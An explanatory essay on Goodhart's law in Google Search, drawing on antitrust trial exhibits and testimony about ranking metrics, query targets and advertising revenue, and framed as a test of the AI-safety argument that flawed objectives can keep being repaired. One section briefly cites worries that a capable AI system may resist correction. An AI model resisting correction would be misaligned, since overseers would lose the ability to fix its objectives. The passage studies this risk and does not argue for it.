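# Google Search and the commercial limits on correcting a ranking metric

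## What is a corrected proxy, and who does the correcting in web search?

A web search engine finds pages that might answer a person's query and ranks them by a score. The person wants a useful page, but software cannot measure usefulness directly, so it measures things that tend to go with usefulness, such as how often a page contains the search words or how many other sites link to it. A score like this is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that people want but find hard to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that we care about education but measure test scores, and we care about good research but count citations.

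A proxy can work well for years while nobody is trying to raise it, but it tends to stop tracking its goal once people or systems optimise for it. This is known as Goodhart's law. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the idea began with the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised it into the familiar wording that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

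A small model that Neth discusses shows why this happens. Suppose we care equally about two things, x and y, neither of which can be negative, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. The total of x and y is highest, at about 6.64, when each is about 3.32. If we can measure only x and we maximize it, all the resources move from y to x. Then y falls to zero, and x and the total are both about 4.25. If we started with 3 of each, the proxy has risen from 3 to about 4.25, while the total we care about has fallen from 6 to about 4.25.

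Maximising such a proxy under limited resources eventually drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level, a general result that Neth takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. This need not be a disaster, since someone who started with 2 of each would end slightly better off, at 4.25 instead of 4. How much harm the proxy does depends on the starting levels and on how far the neglected qualities can fall.

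### Keywords, links and the correction loop

Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page built the prototype of Google as doctoral students at Stanford. Their 1998 paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described a web on which keyword matching was already failing. Only one of the four leading commercial search engines returned its own home page in the top ten results for its own name. Site owners could repeat a word for free, and companies that specialised in manipulating search engines for profit had begun filling pages with text that software would read but visitors would never see.

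Their repair was to count links, on the theory that a link is a kind of citation. The measure, PageRank, gives more weight to a link from a page that itself ranks highly, and less to a link from a page that links to everything. For a page A with pages T₁ to Tₙ linking to it, the formula is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

where C is the number of links going out of a page and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Take a page with two incoming links. One comes from a page that scores 4 and has two outgoing links, the other from a page that scores 1 and has ten. The first adds 1.7 to the score and the second adds 0.085, so a single good link is worth twenty poor ones. Brin and Page offered an intuition for this: a surfer who clicks on links at random, and now and then gets bored and starts again somewhere else, will land most often on the pages with the highest PageRank.

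A site owner controls the words on a page but can't control as easily which other sites link to it. Brin and Page thought that one variant of the measure could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system", but site owners learned to buy links, trade them, and build whole sites just for linking. Google's engineers discounted links they judged to be artificial and added other signals to the formula, and site owners adapted to those too. Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the business of changing web pages so that they rank higher, whether or not they become more useful. *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* describes it as a multibillion-dollar industry that caters to Google's shifting preferences.

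This cycle of gaming, damage and repair is a correction loop, and the corrector is the party that notices the drift and changes the proxy. A corrector needs a way to tell whether a repair worked. In the prototype, trusted users rated search results and the system stored their ratings, so Brin and Page could see how a new formula would have changed the results of all those earlier searches. They called this rudimentary method "far from perfect".

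### The optimistic argument

The people who train AI systems face the same difficulty as the people who rank web pages. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot in practice translate what they want into a formal objective, so that every objective they do write down is a proxy. If proxies fail under pressure, and AI training applies a great deal of pressure, the outlook seems poor. The history of search suggests a reply:

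1. A proxy drifts away from its goal when people or systems optimise for it.
2. People can notice the drift and repair the proxy.
3. Web search has run on such repairs for decades, against well-funded opponents, and it is still useful.
4. So a flawed objective given to an AI system need not end in disaster, as long as people keep repairing it.

Versions of this reasoning are common in writing on AI safety. The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* grants that in most technical fields people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again, and that we can probably fix the problems we can see. It concludes that research should concentrate on the cases where this process fails. In a comment on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), Carl Shulman expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to align further systems, and would largely reverse practices like Facebook's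 maximisation of clicks. But he added that if people had already lost the power to reverse things, they would go on losing control until they had almost none.

Critics have mostly doubted whether the repairs can come in time. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm, and that a capable system may by then resist correction. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes the related complaint that the loop runs only while people can understand the problems and design fixes, and that a large change in the system's circumstances can take that ability away. Search does little to answer either worry, because an engineer can undo a bad ranking change the next day and the ranking formula does nothing to prevent this.

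But the argument also assumes that the corrector wants the original goal and is not pursuing a proxy of its own. This gap would remain even if every problem were visible and every repair easy.

Suppose, as a caricature, that Google kept every ranking change that raised revenue and dropped every change that lowered it. The formula would still change often, and engineers would still remove spam whenever it drove people away. This would look like a healthy correction loop from outside, but the ranking would be converging on revenue, and on usefulness only as far as the two agree. Goodhart's law would then apply to revenue, the measure used to correct the ranking formula, as well as to the formula itself.

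Google Search's survival does not show which of these loops it has been running. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the ruling in an antitrust case against Google, credits the company with the highest-quality search engine in the industry. It also records that many people stay with whichever engine came preset on their device, and that by 2020 nearly 90% of US search queries went through Google. Popularity is rather weak evidence of quality when most people never choose their search engine, so one also has to look at what the corrector was being paid for.

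### How a search engine earns its money

Google Search is free for users. Google charges advertisers, who paid it more than $146 billion in 2021, up from nearly $47 billion in 2014.

When someone types "running shoes", Google's software checks whether the query signals an interest in buying, which in practice means whether any advertiser will pay to appear beside it. About 20% of queries are commercial in this sense, and the other 80% carry no advertisements. For a commercial query, the software runs an auction in the split second before the results appear. Each advertiser has set the most it will pay for a click. The software multiplies that bid by the predicted chance that the person will click on the advertisement, then subtracts an amount meant to reflect people's future engagement with advertisements. The advertisements with the highest scores appear at the top of the page, above the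 unpaid (organic) results. Before the subtraction, a $1 bid with a 20% chance of a click scores higher than a $2 bid with a 5% chance.

The winner pays only if someone clicks, and the price depends on the runner-up's bid and not just on its own. Google's revenue from search is therefore, roughly,

queries × share of queries with ads × ad clicks per such query × price per click

About 200 of every thousand queries are commercial. If one in five of those led to a click on an advertisement, and advertisers paid $1.50 per click (both numbers are invented), the thousand queries would bring in $60. Google calls its advertising revenue per thousand queries RPM.

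A team can try to raise each term in the product. To raise the price per click, for example, Google began in 2019 to swap the scores of the two leading bidders at random from time to time, so that the leader had to bid more to be sure of first place. In its experiments, a 5.74% revenue gain was still present after two months. A change like that leaves the organic results alone, but the number of queries depends on everything people see on the page. The query count is an attractive target because more queries mean more auctions, and anyone can check it on a chart every morning.

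Usefulness is not a factor in the product. It has an indirect effect, since people who find what they want are likely to return, and this is the best reason to expect a company funded by advertising to keep its results good. But someone who types a second query because the first one failed also adds to the count, as does someone who clicks on an advertisement because the page they wanted was too far down.

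### Brin and Page on mixed motives

Brin and Page saw this problem before they founded Google. In "Advertising and Mixed Motives", an appendix to their 1998 paper, they noted that a search for "cellular phone" on their prototype returned, near the top, a study of how phones distract drivers. PageRank had put it there because other pages cited it. Brin and Page wrote that an engine that took money for phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They expected engines that depend on advertising to be "inherently biased" in favour of advertisers, at the expense of the people searching.

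Brin and Page argued that improving a search engine can reduce its advertising revenue even if no advertiser complains, because people need fewer advertisements to find what they are looking for. They had noticed that one major engine did not return a large airline's home page when someone searched for the airline by name, and that the airline had bought an expensive advertisement tied to that query. A better engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary and might have lost the revenue from it. Brin and Page expected some advertising to survive any improvement, because there will always be sellers who want customers to switch products or who have something new to offer.

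Brin and Page also thought that outsiders would struggle to detect bias in search results. OpenText reportedly sold places at the top of its results, which caused an uproar, and the engine did not last. An engine that slightly raised the scores of friendly companies and slightly lowered those of competitors would be much harder to catch, since even experts find search engines difficult to evaluate. Brin and Page expected the market to tolerate this subtler bias. Their remedy was a competitive, transparent search engine in the academic world.

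This evidence is thin. The appendix offers a couple of anecdotes and a prediction from two researchers who had an academic prototype to recommend, and they could not show that the airline page was missing on purpose. It does suggest where to look for bias. If they were right, competition will discourage crude favouritism, and the damage will come mainly from changes too small for users to notice or from problems that nobody fixes. Only someone with access to the company's internal records could detect this damage.

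### United States v. Google

That access came from United States v. Google, a lawsuit over Google's default search contracts. Under these contracts, Apple, Samsung, Mozilla and others made Google the default search engine on their browsers and phones in return for a share of its advertising revenue. Google paid them more than $26 billion in 2021. The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020. After a nine-week trial in the autumn of 2023, the District Court ruled on 5 August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly. Both sides have appealed, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

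Search quality became an issue in the case because the plaintiffs had to prove that Google was a monopolist, meaning a firm that can profitably raise its prices well above the competitive level. People pay nothing to search, so the plaintiffs argued instead that Google could let its results get worse without losing business. The court agreed that this ability is evidence of monopoly power, but it called such direct evidence limited and relied mainly on Google's market share and the obstacles facing rivals. Google does charge for advertising, and examining those prices led to evidence about the company's revenue planning. The court admitted more than 3,500 exhibits. Those listed on the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* page include presentations on ranking, studies of advertising prices and 2019 emails between executives about search and advertising.

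Lawyers chose these documents to win an argument about contracts, so they are not a representative sample of how Google makes decisions. The record is also incomplete because Google failed to preserve some employees' chat messages, though the court declined to punish it for this. Still, the documents date from before the trial, and the people who wrote them were mostly trying to do their jobs. When Google's advertising executives claimed in testimony not to understand such records, or explained them in highly technical terms, the judge gave more weight to what Google's staff had written at the time.

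## How does a search engine tell whether a ranking change helped?

An engineer who changes a ranking formula can immediately see which pages moved up or down, but not whether the new order is more useful. To find out, Google pays raters to judge search results and records ordinary users' clicks. Brin and Page relied on a few trusted users to rate their prototype's results, and Google now has about 16,000 raters around the world.

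### Human raters and the IS score

Pandu Nayak, who led Google's search quality team, explained the rating system in court testimony (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)*, 2023). Raters study a public, 160-page set of guidelines and take a test on it. They judge how well individual results answer a sample of queries. A good result is relevant to the query and, whenever possible, comes from a reliable source. Google combines the judgements into an "information satisfaction" (IS) score between 0 and 100, first for each query and then for the whole sample.

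One point on this scale doesn't mean much by itself, so Nayak's team worked out how dropping Wikipedia from Google's index would affect the IS score. It would fall by about half a point. Google sets yearly targets for raising IS and for a separate measure of how reliable the results are.

Under cross-examination that afternoon, Nayak described how an engineer uses the score (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Google keeps standing samples of perhaps 15,000 queries whose results raters have already judged. To test a change, an engineer runs one of these samples through the modified formula. Most changes only reorder a few pages or bring in a few new ones, so nearly all the results already have ratings, and Google sends only the unrated ones to raters. The engineer then compares the new IS score with the old one. These experiments are cheap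 and need little or no approval. According to a chart that Google showed in court, there were 616,386 of them.

If Google relied on clicks instead of raters, it could mistake bad pages for good ones, because people click on bad pages too. Nayak gave the example of clickbait, which draws people in with its headline. When Google's engineers make small improvements in page quality, their live experiments tend to come out slightly worse, because users still look for the clickbait that the engineers have moved down. Raters with written guidelines can give a page a low rating even if many people click on it.

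Nayak returned to the subject while the court was deciding how to remedy Google's monopoly. The notes in the Justice Department's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) describe clicks as easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for improving the user's experience. They also describe an early ranking signal that compared how often people clicked on a link with how often Google had shown it. People tend to click on whatever is at the top, so rewarding those clicks would have kept the same links there. A Google engineer had to rework the signal to account for a link's position.

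Raters have a different weakness, because they judge results for questions they didn't ask. Someone who has hung heavy pictures before and now has a 500-pound one may want advice that a rater wouldn't recognise as good. Google tells raters to imagine a typical user, and Nayak accepted that this leaves out experts. An internal Google presentation on language models warned that "performance that rocks metrics may not impress users", because users may have years of experience with a topic and raters have only a few minutes to grasp it.

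Other gaps come from the way Google sets up the ratings. Slides from the Justice Department (2023) quote Google's expert witness, who said that Google had decided some years earlier to run all its rater experiments on mobile results. The slides also quote a 2020 Google document on comparisons with Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In one method, Google collected Bing's pages without giving Bing the user's location, which made Google look much better. This is a serious problem for measuring Google's lead over Bing, but it matters less for comparing two versions of Google's own formula, since both go through the same procedure. Advertising is another gap, because neither the relevance nor the reliability of a result depends on how many advertisements appear above it. A page could therefore become more tiresome to use while the ratings of its results stayed the same.

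Google also uses raters' judgements to build the systems that it later tests with them. For most ranking signals, its engineers fit a formula to page content, user clicks and raters' labels, according to the Justice Department's exhibits, which include notes of a call with another Google engineer. Nayak confirmed that Google fine-tunes some of its machine-learning models on IS data. Goodhart's law applies here as well, since a model trained on ratings may become better at earning high ratings than at helping users. DeepRank, a language model that helps to rank pages, may be an example. According to an internal Google newsletter, it seemed able to learn the common sense that raters use to "guesstimate relevance", but not the much larger body of knowledge needed to capture what users prefer.

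Nayak answered that IS works well on average, even if it fails particular users. Google had run experiments that changed the quality of results, and people searched more when IS was higher. This is evidence for the score, and better than the "article of faith" that Nayak said Google had relied on before. But Google was checking its raters' judgements against how much people search, which is itself only a proxy for how much the search engine helps them.

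### From experiment to launch

Ideas that do well in quick experiments go on to slower ones. In 2017, for example, Google's engineers wanted to cut the data used by Navboost, a ranking system based on which results people clicked on for past queries. They proposed keeping 13 months of clicks instead of 18 so that the data would be quicker to process.

Google tested the change on random traffic and also ran a side-by-side, in which raters see the old and new results together and choose the better set. This lets raters judge the results as a whole, but they have to look at every pair afresh, so Google runs far fewer side-by-sides than IS experiments.

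The engineers also ran a live experiment in which Google's software merged the results from the two versions into one list, showed it to users, and recorded which version's results they clicked on. Suppose both versions return pages A and B, but the old one adds C and the new one adds D. If people who see all four pages click on D more often than on C, that counts in favour of the new version. The method uses real people with real questions, but it still has the problems with clicks. It also cannot show whether the new version would bring people back more often, because everyone in the experiment uses a mixture of the two.

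None of these tests found a meaningful loss of quality, and Google launched the change. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google considers human ratings and live traffic when deciding whether to launch a change, along with computing capacity, speed and the complexity of the change.

That list does not include advertising revenue. A Google search engineer quoted by Search Engine Roundtable described setting up experiments that deliberately made results worse. The engineer never learned how these affected advertising revenue, reportedly because Google keeps that information from its search staff. If this is typical, the engineers who tune the ranking formula do not choose changes for the revenue they bring in. Their managers could still steer them towards revenue by setting a target that tends to rise with it.

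A company can also neglect something in its launch process without any commercial motive, as Google did with speed. For years, Google had someone assess how much each launch would slow down the results page, but this person couldn't stop a launch, because Google put quality first. One team added images and another added computation, each with a good case for its own improvement, and the delays accumulated. In 2017 Google found that Bing's results were reaching mobile browsers about 300 milliseconds sooner. According to the notes for one internal presentation, staff raised the alarm every couple of years and even declared a code yellow (Google's name for an internal emergency), "but we keep ending up back here again".

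This resembles the small model that Neth discusses, in which maximising x drives y down, except that Google could easily measure y, which here is page speed. But the measurement did not affect the launch decision. Google later limited how much delay each team could add, and Nayak thought this was working better.

### Why more searches can mean worse results

The number of queries is an unreliable test of a ranking change because failed searches raise it too, though it looks like a simpler test than any of these.

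In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) for 31 October, Ben Gomes, who ran Google Search from 2018 to 2020, called queries "a tricky way to measure growth" because some changes that are good for users reduce the number of queries. If Google turned off spelling correction, for example, people who mistyped a word would often have to search again, and the query count would go up. Gomes said Google would never do this.

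Bing did something similar by accident when a bug in an experiment gave some users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues at Microsoft, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set long-term goals that included a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search, so the bug appeared to be a great success.

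People with bad results had to search again, and the advertisements looked better in comparison. If queries rose by exactly 10% and revenue by exactly 30%, revenue per query rose by about 18% (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18). More than half of the extra revenue therefore came from each query earning more, and the rest from the additional queries. Kohavi and colleagues compared this to a shop that raises its prices and takes in more money at first, but then starts losing customers.

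To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends when the person has been inactive for 30 minutes. The number of users is no help in an experiment, because the experimenters set the size of each group. Queries per session can fall because people found what they wanted or because they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues wanted this number to be low as long as people completed their tasks, but a search engine cannot easily tell when they have. Satisfied people come back more often, so the team instead made sessions per user a key part of the criterion Bing uses to judge experiments.

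Suppose that Bing tests two changes for a month, with 1,000 people in each group. One change answers people faster and the other makes the results worse. (The numbers are invented.)

| Version | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 10,000 |
| Faster answers | 1,000 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 9,350 |
| Worse results | 1,000 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 11,040 |

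With faster answers, people visit 10% more often but make 6.5% fewer queries in total, because they need fewer on each visit. With worse results, they visit 4% less often and make 10.4% more queries. A team that judged changes by total queries would launch the worse results and reject the faster answers, while using sessions per user would reverse both decisions.

If the worse version drove people away, the query count would eventually fall. If 2% of the remaining users left every month and nothing else changed, the total would take five months to fall below the original 10,000. At 0.5% a month, it would take 20 months. The comparison with a shop assumes that customers readily go elsewhere, and Google's default contracts make that less likely. A misleading increase in queries could therefore last longer at Google than at Bing.

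A company may be slow to act even after it notices the problem. Linden (2012), commenting on the Bing paper, recalled that pop-up advertisements had won controlled experiments at Amazon. The ads stayed up for months before staff could show that they made customers less happy and reduced long-term revenue.

The drawback of sessions per user is that it hardly ever changes. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* modelled the changes in this metric across thousands of Bing experiments as a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. A gain of 2% would be eight standard deviations from the average, and the paper would treat it as a sign of a bug. By this standard, the 10% gain in the table is not credible. Many real improvements must be too small for the metric to detect.

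Kohavi, Tang and Xu write in *Introduction and Motivation* that Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other measures, since a team that went by revenue alone might cover the site in advertisements. But if sessions per user barely responds to most changes, a change that raises revenue will usually pass that part of the test even if it makes people slightly less satisfied. The drop in satisfaction would then have to show up in the other measures to be noticed.

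### Google's claims for AI-written answers

Google now puts AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above many search results. It also offers AI Mode, which lets people converse with the search engine. Much of its public case for these features rests on query counts. Google (2025) told investors that AI Overviews "drive meaningful query growth" and that the effect had become stronger. On its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), the company said AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users and was also increasing total queries.

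The best evidence for this is an experiment reported by Gadget Hacks. From September 2024 to April 2025, Google showed AI Overviews to one group of users and withheld them from another. In major markets including the United States and India, usage rose by more than 10% for the kinds of queries where the summaries appear. Eight months is long enough for many annoyed users to drift away, so this is much stronger evidence than a two-week rise would be. But the figure still includes both new questions and questions people had to reword and ask again.

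Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* doesn't separate them either. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that daily AI Mode queries per user in the United States had doubled since launch, that sessions were getting longer, and that many queries led to a follow-up question. It presented these figures as signs that people found the new features more helpful. They may well be, since follow-up questions are a normal part of a conversation, but someone might also ask one because the first answer missed the point. Longer sessions fall under the term in the formula that Kohavi and colleagues found ambiguous.

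In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), came closer to the more informative term by saying that people were "coming back to Search more", but he gave no figure. He also said on the call that queries were at an all-time high (Search Engine Journal, 2026).

More queries per session would be good for Google's revenue, whatever the reason for the increase. Mobile Dev Memo's *Alphabet Q4 2025 earnings* argues that AI features will increase queries per session, so that Google can show more advertisements in total even if each page carries fewer. This doesn't make Google's claims false, and its engineers may decide which AI answers to launch on different grounds from those it gives investors. Query and session counts wouldn't reveal a wrong answer that a user believes, because that user has no reason to search again and may be quite happy to come back the next day. A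 rater who checks the facts could catch the error.

### Which repairs look like improvements

In a 2019 draft email, Gomes predicted that queries would have "a subtly bad effect as a launch metric", even if Google decided not to do anything bad on purpose. Google later began counting semantic user needs, treating each cluster of related queries as one.

A team can make search worse without meaning to, because engineers are poor at predicting what their changes will do. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. A team that tries hundreds of ideas and keeps the ones that raise the number of queries will keep some that hinder people along with some that help them. It will also reject some of the changes that answer people's questions fastest.

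The same selection applies to fixes. Suppose the Bing bug had reached every user, and an engineer found it a year later and tested a fix against the broken version. If users went back to their earlier behaviour, queries per user would fall by about 9% and revenue per user by about 23%. Judged by those two metrics, the fix would look like one of the worst changes ever proposed at Bing.

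## What do Google's internal emails show about query growth and advertising revenue?

Between October 2018 and May 2019, Google's search and advertising executives argued about query growth and advertising revenue because both were falling short of the company's forecasts. Several of their email threads became exhibits in United States v. Google. The public copies omit most of the percentages, but the argument is easy to follow without them.

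### A warning from the head of advertising

The first complaint came from the advertising side. In October 2018, while Google was planning its 2019 budget, a finance executive, Carlos Kirjner, told the head of advertising that finance thought his revenue plan was too cautious. Kirjner said the revenue team itself would give an estimate about $2 billion higher.

The head of advertising, Prabhakar Raghavan (2018), called this idea "laughably off". He had met engineers and product managers who wanted to quit, and many were quitting, because they thought Google paid "lip service to the user experience" while pushing them to hit "heroic monetization milestones". Departing employees, mainly from search advertising, had told him that management held them to a "20% bar". He thought they felt pressed to interfere with the user experience in ways they wouldn't have considered a couple of years earlier.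 The bar was probably a 20% rise in RPM, since the U.S. Department of Justice lists a Google document from the following month whose title calls a plan for such a rise "a Fragile Strategy".

Raghavan was bargaining over targets and staff, so he had a reason to exaggerate the pressure. But he is unlikely to have invented resignations that finance could check, and Kirjner replied that they ought to discuss whether Google was pushing too hard for revenue. However, the warning was about people who worked on advertisements, not those who ranked the organic results.

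A week later, Ben Gomes, who ran Search, forwarded a message about a Wired article on Google and privacy to two colleagues, Nick Fox and Shashi Thakur. Gomes (2018) wrote that growth was the right focus, but that they had to translate it into a benefit for users first, so that they didn't "screw up the long term" with things like excessive notifications.

### The dispute over targets

On 1 February 2019 finance asked the search team for more users. Thakur, who led much of the engineering in Search, forwarded the request to Gomes and Fox under the subject line "Getting ridiculous". The thread ends with a reply from Gomes (2019) and is the fullest record of what the search team thought about its targets.

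Finance wanted to raise the targets for daily active users (DAU), the number of people who use a product on a given day, by 3 to 4 million for desktop computers in the United States and Germany. The increase was about 0.2% of the company-wide goal of 1.85 billion, but the advertising sales teams' quotas assumed these extra users. Someone in finance worried about how it would look if the search team aimed for less than the revenue plan needed. Thakur refused to commit to such a precise number. "There is no lever I have that lets me fine tune dau," he wrote, whereas the ads team could adjust a model to deliver the RPM it wanted. He added that the founders had a good reason for separating search from ads.

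Google was also about to publish its yearly OKRs ("objectives and key results", the targets by which it holds teams to account) to its staff, and one of them would have committed the company to 2% more commercial queries in 2019. Thakur wanted to count the tasks people set out to complete, which he called journeys, but his team was still developing that measure. He suggested promising query growth by 2021 instead. A colleague then asked them to remove the number, because a leak might lead investors to expect it.

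The ads team still wanted an internal target. Fox, the head of product for Search, thought a goal for 2021 would look as if "we're not taking this seriously". Thakur replied that the proposed 1% and 2% figures came from the size of the opportunity, and that nobody had worked out which projects would add up to them.

To get around the problem, Fox proposed that the search team count the projects that increased commercial queries and leave out the ones that reduced them by saving people time. As he understood it, the ads team similarly promised a set of changes and added up the effect of each, rather than promising that RPM would rise overall. Thakur objected that the two kinds of project worked against each other in the same product and for the same user. Fox's rule wouldn't penalize a team for a time-saving change, but it wouldn't give the team any credit for one either, so a team that was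 behind on its target would do better to work on something else.

### Thakur's shopping mall

Thakur explained the conflict with an analogy that he expected to disappoint finance and the ads team. In it, Google Search is a shopping mall, each store is a journey, each product a shopper looks at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an ad. The search team wants people to come back to the mall often, and it knows that shoppers who use a variety of stores grow more attached to it. But the team also wants each store visit to be efficient, and a shopper who finds the right thing quickly looks at fewer products and may buy fewer.

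Thakur thought that efficient visits would pay off in the end, as people returned more often and tried more stores. The difficulty is how long this takes. Suppose that a better layout cuts the number of products people look at per store by 20%. The number of store visits then has to rise by 25% before the total recovers (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). If visits grow by 2% a month, this takes a year, and a sales team with quarterly quotas may have missed several of them by then. (The numbers are invented.)

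Thakur concluded that his team couldn't aim for an exact number of daily users without "hacking" engagement, or for an exact number of queries without abandoning its work on efficiency.

Fox compared Google to a widget factory in which the ads team was responsible for the price of the widgets and the search team for their quantity. The ads team was doing everything it could about the price and felt that the search team wasn't doing enough about the quantity. Fox thought this was true, since the search team didn't focus on quantity, but his instinct was to keep things that way. He noted that the ads team's approach had led to two and a half screens of advertisements on mobile phones, but also "strong revenue growth".

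### The code yellow

On 5 February Jerry Dischler and Shiv Venkataraman, two advertising executives, declared a code yellow for search revenue. In the copy that Fisher (2019), a leader of the team behind Google's Chrome browser, forwarded to Gomes, they gave three causes:

1. Search queries were growing much more slowly than forecast, particularly on desktop computers, and Chrome might be contributing to this.
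2. The ads team was releasing its revenue-raising changes slightly later than it had the year before.
3. Some advertisers and sectors were weak, including car companies and US financial services.

Dischler and Venkataraman wanted the search and Chrome teams to urgently find out why queries were weak. They did not ask for changes to how results were ranked. The emergency would end once the numbers had matched the forecast for at least a week and the ads team was on track to deliver all the launches in its revenue OKRs. The two executives asked everyone to keep the message within a small group, partly because Google took pride in "not asking our teams to worry about revenue".

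Fisher suspected that Microsoft was a large part of the explanation. Many people had recently bought computers with Windows 10, which came with Microsoft's Edge browser. If he was right, Google could learn little about the quality of its results from the missing queries.

Fox told Gomes that he didn't expect the requests to stop. He said that they ran Search, Search was the company's "revenue engine", and revenue was weak, so perhaps this was the new reality of their jobs. Gomes replied that they were "getting too close to the money". He was happy to aspire to more queries and users, and to help investigate a loss of queries, but not to help with a loss of revenue. He said he could be persuaded either way, but worried that "growth is all we are thinking about".

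The ads team ended the code yellow in its seventh week, in late March, after meeting both conditions. Raghavan, who had complained to finance about heroic milestones five months earlier, wrote to Gomes that "heroic RPM engineering" had dealt with the revenue problem. He meant that the ads team had found ways to earn more from the searches it already had. But he warned that the weakness in queries continued "without mitigation", and that Google would badly miss its plan for the year without "drastic steps on the query side".

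Gomes drafted a reply on 23 March and sent it to Fox and Thakur first. He was annoyed because he thought his team had already given up a lot for growth. Gizmodo quotes him complaining that most of the headcount in Search, apart from Google's voice assistant, had gone into growth projects, so much that he worried about "not investing in research or speculation adequately".

Gomes also warned that Google could easily produce more queries in ways that hurt users. It could turn off spelling correction, turn off ranking improvements, or put refinements (suggestions for narrowing a search) all over the page, he wrote, as Goodwin reports in *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was ‘too involved with ads’*. He said that if the company wanted to do such things, it should discuss them. According to Zitron's *The Man Who Killed Google Search*, Gomes was "deeply deeply uncomfortable" with the idea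 and thought the best defence against weak queries was to give people good reasons to come back. In the same draft, he predicted that using queries as a launch metric would do subtle harm.

Others at Google shared Gomes's view. *2019 Commercial OKR* (2019), a Google presentation from the following month, includes a slide on why growth is difficult. The slide warns that short-term query growth is easy to achieve in ways that are bad for users and for the long term.

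### The request to Chrome

The executives knew why some of the queries were missing. Seven months earlier, the Chrome team had changed the browser's address bar in a way that was better for users but led to fewer searches. All the teams involved, including ads, had approved the change, and its effect on queries was what they had expected.

At the end of April 2019, the ads, search and Chrome leaders discussed undoing the change. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, had been willing to do so to "stop the bleeding", but then his team found other ways to increase queries. It was about to release better suggested searches in the address bar, and it planned to test moving searches higher in the list. Sabharwal therefore asked to keep the change. He pointed out that when Chrome removed it for some users as an experiment, people complained on Reddit that the browser had a bug. He also said that the three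 teams now attributed part of the query shortfall to the forecast itself.

Fox agreed that the change was better for users, but he doubted that it mattered much to their overall experience of Chrome. He thought the potential revenue was large and that the greatest harm from reversing the change would be to the Chrome team's morale.

Dischler (2019) replied on 3 May that the company was short of both queries and revenue. If nothing changed, the sales team would miss its quota for the second quarter in a row and Google would disappoint investors again. The code yellow had evidently ended without fixing the first quarter's shortfall, since one good week was enough to meet the first condition. "How badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" he asked. He wanted the group to reconsider the reversal or find some "very scrappy tactical tweaks" that would increase queries. He said he hadn't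 pushed harder because he was proud of Google's "pure approach" and didn't want teams to hear that they were making these changes because ads needed the money.

Sabharwal had suggested releasing the alternatives first and deciding about the reversal at a meeting two weeks later. The thread ends before that meeting, with the reversal still undecided, so it doesn't show that the Chrome team made the browser worse.

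Sabharwal's email does show that Chrome had changed its approach to launches. He wrote that, in hindsight, his team would probably have held back the address-bar change until it had other launches to make up for the lost queries. He had told the team to prioritize work that was good for both users and query volume, which he called a "cultural shift" that they absolutely needed to make. Under such a policy, an improvement that reduces queries may have to wait for another change that makes up for the loss. Nobody had decided to do anything bad, but about five weeks after Gomes wrote his draft, queries had become close to a launch metric in Chrome.

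### What Gomes told the court

Google called Gomes as a witness on 31 October 2023. He told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the February thread was about how to set a goal that search and ads could share. He said he had never liked using queries for this purpose, and that he wrote "too close to the money" in "a moment of some frustration" over one particular OKR. He disagreed when the government's lawyer suggested that the ads team was thinking of the short run and he was thinking of the long run. He said the ads team also wanted users and business for the long run, and that "there's no difference in what our incentives are".

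Gomes said that he wrote the March draft partly to vent his annoyance, and that he didn't believe he had sent it to Raghavan. He had taken Raghavan to mean that the search team wasn't doing enough, and he overstated his case in response. Most of the ranking teams were working on ideas that might or might not succeed. The growth projects were meant to serve more of people's needs, which would bring in more queries, and he saw no necessary conflict between the two goals.

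He said Google would never use the harmful ways of raising queries that he had listed. He testified that he had no part in setting revenue targets, that he was often absent from discussions about revenue, and that his team had "no way of growing queries directly unless we do a better job with search".

Much of this fits the documents. The February thread is about OKRs, and listing bad ideas in order to object to them isn't proposing them. Even in private, Gomes said he wanted more queries and more users. A minor detail of his testimony, that he wrote the February email at six in the morning, looks doubtful because the times in the exhibits' headers seem to be in universal time. If so, he wrote it at about ten at night in California, a quarter of an hour after Fox's message.

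His claim that search and ads had the same incentives is harder to accept. They may well have wanted the same thing over ten years, but Thakur described the dispute in February as one between short-term and long-term objectives, and in May Dischler was asking how much the group cared about the current quarter. A team can sincerely want loyal users in 2029 and still press for more queries by the end of June. Queries can also increase without search getting better, as they did in Chrome's own experiment when the browser went back to the worse address bar.

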